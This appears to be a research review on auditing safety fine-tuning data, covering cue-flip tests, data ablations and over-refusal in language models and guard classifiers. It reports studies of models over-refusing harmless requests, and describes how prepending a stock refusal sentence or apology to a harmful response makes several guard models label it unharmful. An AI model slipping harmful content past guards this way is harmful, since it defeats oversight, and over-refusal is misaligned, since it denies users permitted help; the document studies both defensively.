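Suppose an audit of the fine-tuning data has linked the word "kill" to refusals. The auditor predicts that if a model answers "How do I stop a frozen process?", it will refuse "How do I kill a frozen process?", and writes many such pairs using prompts from outside the training data. The auditor also needs control edits, such as changing "stop" to "halt", because any rewording may change the model's decision. The effect of "kill" is the share of decisions that flip when it replaces "stop", minus the share that flip after the control edit.

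Ravuru and Srivastava automated a version of this. One language model rewrites each example to remove the cue, a short program confirms that the cue has gone, and a second language model checks that the label still holds. They then average the change in the probability that the tested model gives to the cue's label:

Δp = p(label | edited input) − p(label | original input).

They conclude that the model relies on the cue if this probability falls by more than a small threshold and the fall is statistically significant.

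### Refusals in the training data of guard models

The most detailed safety example concerns guard models, separate classifiers that label prompts or responses as harmful or not. Developers use them to block harmful text going into or coming out of a chat model. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two datasets for training guards, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, and counted the labels on responses to harmful prompts.

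| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled unharmful, and only 114 of the 19,750 in GR-Train are labeled harmful. Labeling every refusal unharmful and every other response harmful would get 89% of these labels right in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train, compared with 61% and 52% for always choosing the more common label. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) built GR-Train from four existing datasets, and 86,759 of GR-Train's 127,544 examples come from WildGuardMix, so the two counts aren't independent evidence.

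The gap arises because developers usually get unharmful responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful responses from models without it. To make WildGuardMix, *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) sent synthetic prompts to several models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. This produced matched refusals and answers, but probably few responses that combined refusal wording with harmful content.

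The labelling probably explains why the WildGuardMix count is exactly zero. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the responses. Under their published instructions, GPT-4 judges whether a response is harmful only "if the Assistant's response does not refuse the request". If they used these instructions for the training data, a refusal could not be labelled harmful.

The table also counts responses by label, not by whether they contain a refusal phrase. Under Rao and colleagues' rule for human annotators, a response that refuses at first and then gives the instructions counts as compliance. Some of the 8,341 harmful "compliance" responses may therefore contain refusal phrases, in which case the phrases would predict the labels less well than the table suggests. Searching the responses for common refusal phrases would show how well they predict the labels.

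To build the guard dataset in *Aegis2.0*, here called Aegis2, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) first generated responses with Mistral-7B-v0.1, an early model that complied with many harmful requests, so there were few refusals. They then had a newer model write 5,200 safe responses, using strategies such as refusing outright, offering other help, explaining the possible consequences and steering the conversation towards a safer topic.

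### The detection failure rate

Feng, Zang and colleagues predicted that guards trained on lopsided data would pass a harmful response if it contained a refusal sentence. They took 282 responses labeled harmful from WildGuard's test set and inserted a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" at the start, leaving the prompt and the rest of the response unchanged. The three refusal sentences they used were based on the most frequent refusals in WildGuardMix.

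For a harmful response x and an inserted sentence s, let F(x, s) be 1 if the guard labels x harmful but labels the version with s unharmful, and 0 otherwise. The detection failure rate over N harmful responses is

(1/N) Σ max F(x, s),

where the sum runs over the responses and the maximum over the three sentences. A response therefore counts once if any of the three sentences flips the guard's decision.

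The control rate uses the same formula with three sentences that are not refusals. One is an unrelated fact about Paris, one mentions "safety considerations" and one introduces the requested information. These controls help separate the effect of a refusal from the effects of extra text, safety vocabulary and a typical chatbot opening. The table gives both rates as percentages.

| Guard and number of parameters | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
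|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner, 1 billion | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| LlamaGuard3, 1 billion | Not disclosed | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| LlamaGuard3, 8 billion | Not disclosed | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | Not disclosed | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | Not disclosed | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8 billion | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
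| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4 billion | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

The 37.7% figure understates WildGuard's weakness because it is calculated over all the harmful responses, including those the guard had already missed. WildGuard caught only 67% of the unmodified responses, so the refusal sentences flipped its decision on more than half of those it had caught. The control sentences flipped its decision on about two responses in total.

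The two guards trained on Aegis2 data failed only slightly more often with refusal sentences than with control sentences. For the larger LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard models, the gap was about two percentage points, or roughly six responses, which could be due to chance. The effect was much clearer for the smaller LlamaGuard3.

Feng and colleagues also inserted the refusal sentences in the middle and at the end of responses, and repeated the experiment on the Aegis2 test set. The guards trained on WildGuardMix and GR-Train again had the highest failure rates overall, and some guards with undisclosed data also failed often. However, the team reports control rates only for insertions at the start of responses in WildGuard's test set, so some of the failures in the other settings may come from inserting any text at all.

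### What kind of cue do the guards use?

WildGuard seems to react to more than a single word. The fragment "fulfill your request" flipped none of its decisions, "I cannot" flipped 4.6%, "I cannot fulfill" flipped 10.0%, and the whole sentence flipped 21.4%. A version that began with an apology flipped 37.7%. Feng and colleagues infer that the effect grows as the wording becomes a more complete refusal.

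Familiar wording could explain part of this pattern, since a longer fragment also matches more of a common refusal in the training data. Another test sentence, "I cannot provide information or guidance on this topic", is also a complete refusal but flipped only 7.1% of WildGuard's decisions. Both the meaning of the sentence and its resemblance to the training data may matter.

The smaller guard in each family had a higher detection failure rate than the larger one, averaged over both test sets and all three positions. The gap was 6.3 percentage points for GuardReasoner, 7.5 for LlamaGuard3 and 7.0 for Qwen3Guard. The two GuardReasoner models learned from the same data, so the imbalance in that data alone can't determine how strongly a guard relies on the cue.

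Apologies can also mislead the judges that score responses. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) describes adding apologies to responses to test whether judges would rate them safer, on the reasoning that models often apologise when they refuse unsafe requests. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which surface features, especially apologies, shifted judges' safety preferences by up to 98%.

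### Does the guard simply mistake the response for a refusal?

A guard might label a response unharmful because it classifies the response as a refusal. If so, its refusal label should change whenever its harm label does. Feng and colleagues checked this in the five guards that give both labels. When WildGuard's harm label changed from harmful to unharmful, its refusal label also changed in 61.6% of cases, compared with only 18.6% for the larger Qwen3Guard. In many cases, then, a refusal sentence made the guard label a response unharmful while still labelling it as compliance.

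The team then looked for which parts of seven guards' networks produced the shortcut, leaving out the two guards trained on Aegis2 data. They learned an on-off switch for every attention head and neuron in each guard. To do this, they used examples where a refusal sentence had flipped the decision, along with ordinary refusals and answers whose labels they wanted to preserve. Permanently switching off the selected parts, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total, cut the average detection failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards still recognised 96.9% of genuine refusals, down from 98.9%.

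The guards can lose most of the shortcut and still recognise refusals, which suggests that the two depend partly on different components. The separation is incomplete, though. Switching off only neurons in WildGuard eliminated the failures at the start of responses, but its ability to identify harmful responses collapsed.

Some of the improvement may also come from guards becoming more likely to label any response harmful. After the change, the smaller LlamaGuard3 caught 77% of unmodified harmful responses, up from 64%. But the published scores imply that the share of responses it flagged correctly, out of all those it flagged as harmful, fell from about 70% to 56%.

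### What a cue-flip test can miss

A guard that ignores refusal sentences may still rely on an untested cue. Gardner and colleagues note the same limit for contrast sets.

Automated searches can add to the list of candidate cues. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose cues from unlabelled examples and write each one as a short program that detects it. They then kept the cues that predicted labels in two separate parts of the data. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, this search found apologetic refusals without any hint to look for them, and these refusals predicted the label perfectly wherever they appeared. The search misses anything that a short program can't detect, such as a general topic or style.

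Testing cues one at a time can also miss combinations. Suppose a guard passes any response that contains either an apology or an offer of other help. Removing the apology from a response that has both won't change the decision. If the guard requires both, adding an apology to a response that has neither won't change the decision either. Removing several cues together can reveal that a guard accepts any one of them, but the auditor can't tell how much each one contributed. Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT on ten cues in a dataset of toxic comments. When they removed overlapping cues together, they found that BERT relied on all ten, but one failed the test when they removed it alone.

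An edit may also change the meaning of the text. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026), which examines guards that approve or block the actions of AI agents, counts a flip as evidence of a shortcut only if the edit preserves the information relevant to safety. Adding a sentence to an otherwise unchanged response meets this condition fairly easily. Editing prompts is harder, since changing "kill" to "thank" in "How do I kill my boss?" removes the harm as well as the cue. Even with automatic checks on meaning, 6 of 100 accepted edits that Ravuru and Srivastava audited had changed the correct label.

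A negative result can be hard to interpret when a test removes a word but keeps the text's meaning fixed. On film reviews, none of 13 word cues that strongly predicted a positive or negative label had a significant effect when removed. But a rewrite that keeps a review positive must express the praise in other words, so there was little reason to expect the model's prediction to change. An auditor who replaced "kill" with "murder" would have the same problem.

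### Did the training data cause the shortcut?

The flips show that WildGuard's decisions depend on refusal wording, since the harmful text stayed the same and the control sentences had almost no effect. The added refusals don't justify the flips, because the reader still receives all the harmful content, and under Rao and colleagues' own rule, a refusal followed by an answer counts as compliance.

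The evidence that the imbalance in the data caused this dependence is weaker. The guards trained on the two lopsided datasets did worst with refusal sentences overall, and those trained on Aegis2 data did best, but the guards differ in other ways too:

- Rao and colleagues built WildGuard on Mistral-7B-v0.3. It states whether the response is a refusal immediately before stating whether it is harmful, which could strengthen the link between the two.
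- Liu and colleagues built GuardReasoner on Llama models of different sizes. It writes out its reasoning before giving labels, and it went through an extra stage of preference training.
- Ghosh and colleagues built their Aegis2 guard on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a training method that updates few parameters, and trained the guard to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe.

It is also unclear which property of Aegis2 would have helped. Ghosh and colleagues labelled refusals as safe, and all 5,200 responses they added were meant to be safe, so they didn't supply the missing combination of refusal wording and harmful content. Feng and colleagues point instead to the variety of the safe responses. Variety could help if it meant that refusal phrases accounted for a smaller share of the safe labels, but Feng and colleagues give no counts for Aegis2 like those for the other two datasets.

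The question also remains open for the guards with undisclosed training data. LlamaGuard3's training set may have the same gap, or its base model may have associated refusals with safety before guard training.

Feng and colleagues didn't retrain any guard on corrected data. A direct test would train one base model on WildGuardMix twice, adding harmful responses that contain refusal phrases in the first run and the same number of ordinary harmful responses in the second. If the gap in the data causes the shortcut, the guard from the first run should have a much lower detection failure rate.

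*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a guard on WildGuardMix, with and without written reasoning. Applying the refusal-sentence test to the version without reasoning would give a fairer comparison with Ghosh and colleagues' guard, which started from the same base model.

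## What does retraining without one group of examples show?

A data ablation, or retraining without a chosen group of examples, can directly test whether the training data causes a behaviour such as WildGuard's refusal shortcut. If nothing else changed between the two runs, a clear difference from the model trained on all the data is stronger evidence of cause than a count or a cue flip. In practice, it is hard to remove examples without changing anything else, and the same deletion can barely affect results on one test but make them much worse on another.

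### Three ways to arrange the runs

Let D be the full training data, S a group of examples within it, and m(D) some measured behaviour of a model trained on D, such as the percentage of harmless prompts it refuses. The effect of S is

m(D) − m(D without S).

If the model trained on everything refuses 5% of harmless prompts and the one trained without S refuses 30%, the effect of S is −25 percentage points.

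A leave-one-out design retrains the model without each group, one at a time. It measures what a group adds when all the others are present, which may be very little. *DU-Shapley* (2023), a paper on estimating the value of datasets, notes that a dataset tends to add little to a large collection, so it measures what each dataset adds to a random subset of the others.

In an only-one-in design, the auditor instead starts from a common base, such as general instruction data with no safety examples, and adds only one group for each training run. This measures what each group does without the others.

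A factorial design trains a model on every combination of groups. It includes all the runs of the leave-one-out and only-one-in designs, but k groups require 2ᵏ models. Four groups need 16 models, compared with five for either of the other designs.

### What should replace the removed examples?

Suppose a training mix contains 300,000 general examples, 100,000 refusals and 100,000 benign look-alikes. Deleting the look-alikes makes training a fifth shorter and raises the share of refusals from 20% to 25%. If over-refusal then rises, the auditor can't tell whether the cause was the loss of the look-alikes themselves or the higher share of refusals. Replacing the look-alikes with 100,000 neutral examples, such as recipes and algebra questions, keeps the training length and the share of refusals the same.

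The proportions of the training data can matter by themselves. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) varied the share of general data in the safety fine-tuning of a small Brazilian Portuguese model from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal changed with the share but didn't consistently rise or fall, so an auditor couldn't correct for a change in proportions with a simple formula.

The effect of dataset size is no easier to predict. Li, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model on whole safety datasets and on random samples of 2,400 examples from each (*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, 2026). Using all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples instead of 2,400 reduced average harmful compliance from 18% to 11% and average over-refusal from 37% to 29%. Going from 2,400 to 19,000 examples of TRIDENT-Edge, which has no benign look-alikes, changed both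 averages by three percentage points or less.

Neutral data can also change a model's behaviour, so the auditor needs a model trained on neutral data for comparison. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) included one in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and measured how often it refused harmless requests inside jailbreak framings.

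| Further training | Framed harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Plain harmless prompts | 32.4% |
| The same number of framed harmful prompts | 83.8% |
| The same framed harmful prompts, plus as many framed harmless ones | 49.0% |

Over-refusal was 61 points higher after training on harmful prompts than in the original model. Training on plain harmless prompts raised it by 10 points, so only about 51 points can be due to the harmful prompts themselves. In a smaller model, the plain harmless prompts also cut compliance with framed harmful requests from 20.1% to 11.8%, even though they included no harmful requests.

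The run in the last row had twice as many examples as the one above it. Gupta and colleagues report a control of matching length that was trained only on plain harmless prompts and refused 30.5%. But they did not train a model on the harmful prompts plus an equal number of plain harmless ones, so adding helpful examples of any kind might have caused some of the fall from 83.8% to 49.0%.

### The WildJailbreak ablations

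The best-known ablation of safety fine-tuning data comes from *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, the WildJailbreak paper. The team removed the refusals from Tulu2Mix, a collection of general instruction data, and kept about 300,000 examples. They then added 50,000 examples of each of WildJailbreak's four types: plain harmful, plain harmless, framed harmful and framed harmless. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on the resulting 500,000 examples for two passes, then trained other models with only some of the four types.

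The table gives percentages. HarmBench is a public set of harmful requests, which are asked plainly here. The WildJailbreak team wrote the framed test prompts separately from the training data but by the same method.

| Safety examples added | HarmBench: complied | XSTest unsafe: refused | XSTest safe: refused | Framed harmful: complied | Framed harmless: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 79.5 | 8.4 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
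| All four types | 3.1 | 86.5 | 8.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Both harmful types | 5.7 | 88.5 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| Both plain types | 1.9 | 83.5 | 6.4 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0 | 90.5 | 10.4 | 58.2 | 2.0 |
| Both framed types | 20.8 | 81.0 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Framed harmful only | 32.1 | 83.5 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 54.8 |

The paper concludes that all four types are indispensable, but these runs cover seven of the 16 possible combinations, and none leaves out exactly one type. The evidence of need is weakest for the plain harmless examples, although adding them to the plain harmful ones cut refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 26 to 16 out of 250.

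### Were the runs the same size?

The paper doesn't state how many examples each of these ablated runs used. If the team deleted the unwanted types without replacing them, the run with both harmful types had 100,000 safety examples instead of 200,000, and the run with only framed harmful examples had 50,000.

An appendix reports a second set of runs that compares training sets of the same size. The team halved the general data to 150,000 examples and added between 2,000 and 60,000 safety examples, drawn from all four types, only the plain types, or only the framed types. With 60,000 plain examples, the model complied with 0.6% of HarmBench requests but 57.0% of framed harmful ones. With 60,000 framed examples, the figures were 15.7% and 2.8%. With an equal mixture of all four types, they were 2.5% and 2.3%. The conclusion that a model needs both plain and framed examples therefore holds when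 the training sets are the same size.

The team ran no such check for the harmless examples. A smaller dataset can't easily explain the jump to 54.4%, because the model refused only 8.8% of framed harmless prompts when trained with just 2,000 safety examples, drawn equally from the four types. The higher share of refusals in the training data is a more serious alternative explanation, and only a run with neutral replacements could rule it out. But every run already included about 300,000 general examples, so adding another 100,000 would probably not have made much difference.

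### One deletion, several conclusions

Removing both harmless types raised refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 22 to 25 of 250 (8.8% to 10.0%), a difference that could easily be chance. On the framed harmless prompts, the same deletion raised refusals from 4 to 136 of 250 (1.6% to 54.4%). A team that tested only on XSTest would have concluded that the 100,000 examples in the harmless half of the dataset had almost no effect.

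XSTest was unlikely to detect the problem because its prompts are short and direct, while the over-refusal occurred on long prompts with role-play and invented rules. The plain harmful examples are similar in style to XSTest's prompts, but training on them caused little over-refusal on XSTest, even without their harmless counterparts.

XSTest is also a poor measure of what this model learned from the refusals. Without any WildJailbreak data, the model already refused 79.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. Adding all 200,000 safety examples raised this to 86.5%, a gain of 14 prompts out of 200. On HarmBench, the same examples cut compliance from 59.1% to 3.1%.

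Whether the harmless examples make the model more or less safe depends on the test. Removing them lowered compliance with the team's own framed harmful prompts from 1.7% to 0.2%, as expected of a model that refuses more. But when the team wrapped HarmBench requests in older jailbreak templates that users had circulated online, removing the harmless examples raised compliance from 14.0% to 36.7%. The paper says the model trained only on harmful examples "excels at refusing harmful queries", which is true of XSTest and the team's own prompts but not of these templates.

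The reason for the increase is unclear. The loss of training examples may have contributed, but in the size-matched runs, a model with just 10,000 framed examples, half of them harmless, complied with 26.3% of the template prompts, compared with 44.3% for the model trained on framed harmful examples alone. Without framed harmless examples, a model may learn to refuse one style of framing rather than look for the request inside it, and so fail when the style changes.

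### Refusals that turn into answers

The WildJailbreak team filtered the general data because some of Tulu2Mix's responses to harmful prompts began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to continue from the earlier part of a response, so these examples make harmful content more likely to follow a refusal. The team wanted the model to learn consistent refusals from WildJailbreak.

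The filter deleted every example containing certain stock phrases, such as "I apologize, but". This removed sound refusals along with the contradictory ones. It probably also removed replies unrelated to harm, since another phrase was the start of a statement that the model has no personal opinions or feelings.

The filtering also served as an ablation. The model trained on the original Tulu2Mix complied with 20.8% of HarmBench requests, compared with 59.1% for the model trained on the filtered version. So the deleted examples, which included the contradictory responses, had on balance taught the model to refuse. No run removes only the contradictory responses, and none adds WildJailbreak to the unfiltered data, so the paper's results don't show how much damage the contradictions did.

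A model trained without refusals still refused 79.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. The general data may have contained many refusals that the phrase filter missed because they were worded differently. The team also gave the judge, GPT-4, a broad definition of refusal that included warning the user that the action was improper, whereas the HarmBench classifier checked whether the response supplied the harmful content. An auditor who deletes a group of examples should therefore search the remaining data for others that teach the same behaviour, and check that the judge measures that behaviour.

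### Removing parts of a vision-language dataset

Vision-language models take images as well as text, and some can mark a location in an image with a point or a box, which a robot or other program can then act on. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) found that models often refused a harmful question when the answer would be text but complied when asked to mark the answer in the image. One such question was which object to put on a fast conveyor belt so that it would fall off and hurt someone nearby.

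They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, on a mixture of 3,068 examples: 120 refusals of harmful requests, 1,400 benign look-alikes and 1,548 ordinary tasks that asked the model to locate objects. The harmful requests and the look-alikes came in two forms, one asking for text and one for a location. They then removed parts of the mixture and retrained from the original model each time.

The table shows the results as percentages. The harmful requests in the third column ask for a location. The next two columns cover harmless requests for a location, first on topics related to direct harm and then to social stereotypes. MOSSBench contains harmless questions that look suspicious and ask for text. PointArena measures whether the model can locate things correctly.

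| Part removed | Examples left | Harmful: refused | Harmless, harm topics: refused | Harmless, stereotype topics: refused | MOSSBench: refused | PointArena: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,068 | 96.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 24.7 | 65.4 |
| All look-alikes | 1,668 | 99.8 | 68.0 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 65.1 |
| Ordinary location tasks | 1,520 | 96.1 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 26.3 | 66.7 |
| Refusals and look-alikes that ask for a location | 2,568 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 65.9 |
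| Refusals and look-alikes that ask for text | 2,048 | 94.2 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 55.0 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary location tasks and look-alikes that ask for a location | 1,120 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.3 | 6.7 |

When trained without the look-alikes, the model refused most harmless requests on all three tests. It still located objects as well as before, so it had not lost the ability to answer. As with WildJailbreak, plenty of ordinary helpful examples did not prevent the over-refusal.

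The team did not replace the examples they removed, so the second run had little more than half as many as the first, and the share of refusals rose from 3.9% to 7.2%. The third run serves as a control because it lost a similar number of examples and its share of refusals rose further, to 7.9%. Its over-refusal nevertheless stayed within two points of the full mixture's on every test, so removing the look-alikes must have mattered because of what they contained. Each row describes a single trained model, and repeated training runs vary, but a rise from 1.3% to 100% is far too large to attribute to that variation.

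The next two rows show how narrowly some of the training worked. Training on refusals and look-alikes that ask for text had almost no benefit for requests that ask for a location. The model refused 1.8% of harmful location requests afterward, down from 9.7% before any fine-tuning. Training on examples that ask for a location taught the model to refuse harmful questions in text, but without look-alikes in text form, refusals on MOSSBench rose to 55.0%. A simple shortage of refusals is an unlikely explanation for the poor result on location requests. The run without location examples kept only 20 refusals, compared with 100 in the run without text examples, but Shayegani and colleagues point out that those 20 were enough to raise refusals of harmful questions in text.

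### Redundant and complementary groups

Two groups of examples may teach the same thing, so removing either one alone makes no difference. They may also have an effect only in combination, so that removing either one eliminates the whole effect. The table gives an invented example of each case.

In the first case, groups A and B are two sets of refusals to burglary requests, written by different people, and the auditor measures the share of burglary requests the model refuses. In the second, group A contains refusals to burglary requests and group B contains harmless questions about locks, and the auditor measures the share of contrast pairs for which the model refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one.

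| Training data | Redundant groups: requests refused | Complementary groups: pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 10% | 5% |
| A only | 90% | 10% |
| B only | 90% | 5% |
| Both | 92% | 85% |

Removing either A or B from the redundant pair lowers the score by two points, but removing both lowers it by 82. A leave-one-out test would therefore wrongly suggest that neither group matters. With the complementary pair, removing A lowers the score by 80 points and removing B lowers it by 75. Those losses add up to 155 points, but the two groups together raised the score by only 80, so the losses can't be each group's share of the improvement.

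An only-one-in test gives the opposite verdicts. Each redundant group adds 80 points by itself, while the complementary groups add 5 and 0. The disagreement has a simple measure, called the interaction:

m(both) − m(A only) − m(B only) + m(neither).

The interaction is −78 points for the redundant pair and +75 points for the complementary pair. An interaction of zero would mean that each group has the same effect whether or not the other is present.

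The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit, averages a group's effect over every order in which an auditor could add the groups. With two groups, this is the average of the only-one-in and leave-one-out effects. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyses a simple setting in which a model needs only one example of each kind to learn that kind. If every kind has at least two examples, every example has a leave-one-out value of zero, whereas the Shapley value divides the credit for a kind equally among its examples. The Shapley value therefore avoids the misleading zeros, but averaging hides how the groups interact. In the invented example, the redundant groups score 41 points each and the complementary ones 42.5 and 37.5, so the two cases look much the same from these values alone. Reporting all four rows is more informative.

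In the vision-language experiments, two parts of the mixture redundantly taught the model to give locations: the ordinary location tasks and the look-alikes that asked for a location. PointArena success was 65.4% with the full mixture, 66.7% without the ordinary location tasks, 65.9% without those look-alikes, and 6.7% without either. Leave-one-out results alone would have suggested that the model didn't need any examples of giving a location.

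The runs differed in more than the two parts. The run without the second part also lacked the refusals of location requests, while the run without either part kept them as its only examples that asked for a location. The model in that run may therefore have learned to refuse such requests rather than forgotten how to answer them. The judge could not separate these explanations because it counted an empty answer as a refusal. In a variant of that run, the training refusals kept the usual output format and gave dummy coordinates. The model then got 52.5% of PointArena right but still refused at least 95% of the harmless location requests on both topics, so lost ability can't fully explain the refusals.

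In WildJailbreak, the effect of framed harmless examples depended on whether the training data also included framed harmful ones. With no plain examples in the mix, the model refused 0.8% of framed harmless prompts before any safety training, 54.8% after training on framed harmful examples, and 2.8% after training on both framed types. Adding the framed harmless examples to the framed harmful ones therefore cut over-refusal by 52 points. There was no run with framed harmless examples alone, but they could have cut over-refusal by at most 0.8 points, since that was the rate before safety training.

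The same paper's appendix does contain one complete set of four runs, for two older public datasets that the team added to the filtered general data. These were the Helpful and Harmless data, which the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues had found to be full of poor responses, and the Safe RLHF data. Both consist of ranked pairs, and the team trained the model to reproduce the preferred responses. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that each model complied with.

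| | Without Safe RLHF | With Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| **Without Helpful and Harmless** | 59.1 | 77.4 |
| **With Helpful and Harmless** | 45.3 | 69.2 |

The Helpful and Harmless data cut compliance by 13.8 points without the Safe RLHF data and by 8.2 points with it. The difference of 5.6 points, or nine of the 159 requests, could be chance. The Safe RLHF data raised compliance by 18.3 points without the Helpful and Harmless data and by 23.9 points with it, even though its makers collected it to make models safer. The WildJailbreak team suspect that the relative labels in such datasets cause this.

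## How closely must the helpful examples resemble the refused ones?

In the WildJailbreak ablations, a model trained on about 300,000 general examples still refused more than half of the harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. The content of helpful examples seems to matter more than their number, because a helpful example discourages a shortcut only if it contains the cue that the shortcut relies on. Suppose the refused prompts in a dataset often mention filing cabinets, and the helpful ones are about recipes and algebra. A model that refuses everything about filing cabinets then has the same training loss as one that recognises burglary, however many recipes the developers add.

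### How a refusal spreads to other prompts

Equal loss doesn't explain why a model would learn the broader rule. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation based on how one training step affects other prompts. Let z(x) be the scores a model gives to each possible first token of its response to a prompt x. Training on x with the desired response y changes the scores for another prompt x′ by approximately

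Δz(x′) ≈ −η K(x′, x) G(x, y),

where η is the step size and G(x, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, which reflects the model's current error on x. K(x′, x) is the product of two gradients, ∇z(x′)∇z(x)ᵀ, taken over the model's parameters. It is large when changing the same parameters would affect the scores for both prompts. A step that makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful prompt can therefore make it more likely to refuse a harmless one too.

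Lu and colleagues estimated the size of K for 25 harmful prompts and 25 safe look-alikes from XSTest, and for 25 ordinary instructions. It was high between the harmful prompts and the look-alikes, and safety fine-tuning barely changed it. But the size of K has no sign, so it can't show whether refusal will rise or fall. It also doesn't track resemblance in any simple way, since it was larger between the look-alikes and the ordinary instructions than among the ordinary instructions.

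The effect of training on a helpful example spreads to other prompts by the same formula. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 between a harmful prompt and its look-alike, and 0.1 between a recipe question and either of them. A step towards refusing the harmful prompt raises the tendency to refuse it by 1 unit and the tendency to refuse the look-alike by 0.8. An equal step towards answering the recipe question lowers both by 0.1, to 0.9 and 0.7. If the helpful step is on the look-alike instead, the harmful prompt ends at 0.2 and the look-alike at −0.2. Training on the look-alike therefore corrects the over-refusal, but it also cancels most of the learned refusal of the harmful prompt.

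Adding more recipes doesn't solve the problem either. Once the model answers recipe questions confidently, its error G on them is close to zero, so further examples change very little.

On this account, the resemblance that matters is in the model's internal representations, and it may not be obvious to a reader. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that rewrites harmful prompts into harmless ones and uses these representations to select the most challenging rewrites.

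### Removing the harm and keeping the rest

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether models learn to refuse the harmless parts of harmful prompts. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt, then rewrite the prompt to keep those events and remove the harm. They call what is left a refusal trigger, and they kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. For example, a prompt asking how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became one asking how to access the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

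GPT-4o also produced three looser versions of each remainder. The first only rewords it, the second may drop one element, and the third may drop any number of them. In the filing cabinet example, the third version is a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The team then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that its publisher describes as uncensored. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused. In the last column, each helpful example had four times the weight of each refusal.

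| Harmless test prompt | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals and general helpful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Reworded | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 |
| Up to one element dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Any number dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The 100% refusal rate is weak evidence that the model learned particular cues. A model trained only on refusals can minimise its loss by refusing everything, and this one also refused nearly all of the loosest versions. The last column is more informative because the training there included helpful answers as well as refusals, and the model refused less often as the wording moved further from the training prompts.

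A second model, Llama 2, showed a similar decline with general helpful data, from refusing 66.9% of the remainders to 31.7% of the loosest versions. But part of this gap existed before the training, when the model refused 22.2% of the remainders and 3.2% of the loosest versions.

Xue and colleagues also found that the ordinary user questions Llama 2 refused were closer to the refusal triggers, in the model's internal activations, than the ones it answered. This fits the idea that refusal spreads to similar prompts, although it is only a correlation.

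### 248 matched examples against 22,000 general ones

If the remainders cause over-refusal, training on them paired with helpful answers should reduce it. Xue and colleagues trained models on the same set of refusals plus either 248 of these matched examples or about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions.

The table gives percentages. Koala contains ordinary user questions, GSM-8K contains school mathematics problems, and the hard part of OR-Bench contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and that strong models tend to refuse. SORRY-Bench contains harmful requests. In the last three rows, the team used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward instead of supervised fine-tuning.

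| Model | Helpful data | Koala: refused | GSM-8K: refused | OR-Bench: refused | SORRY-Bench: complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Untrained baseline | 5.0 | 0 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
| | Alpaca | 57.2 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 1.4 |
| | Matched | 21.1 | 1.0 | 59.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | Untrained baseline | 3.3 | 0 | 10.4 | 90.7 |
| | Alpaca | 43.3 | 30.4 | 99.6 | 0.5 |
| | Matched | 15.0 | 0 | 51.6 | 4.9 |
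| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Untrained baseline | 5.0 | 0 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
| | Alpaca | 6.7 | 0 | 98.5 | 8.2 |
| | Matched | 4.4 | 0 | 57.1 | 25.3 |

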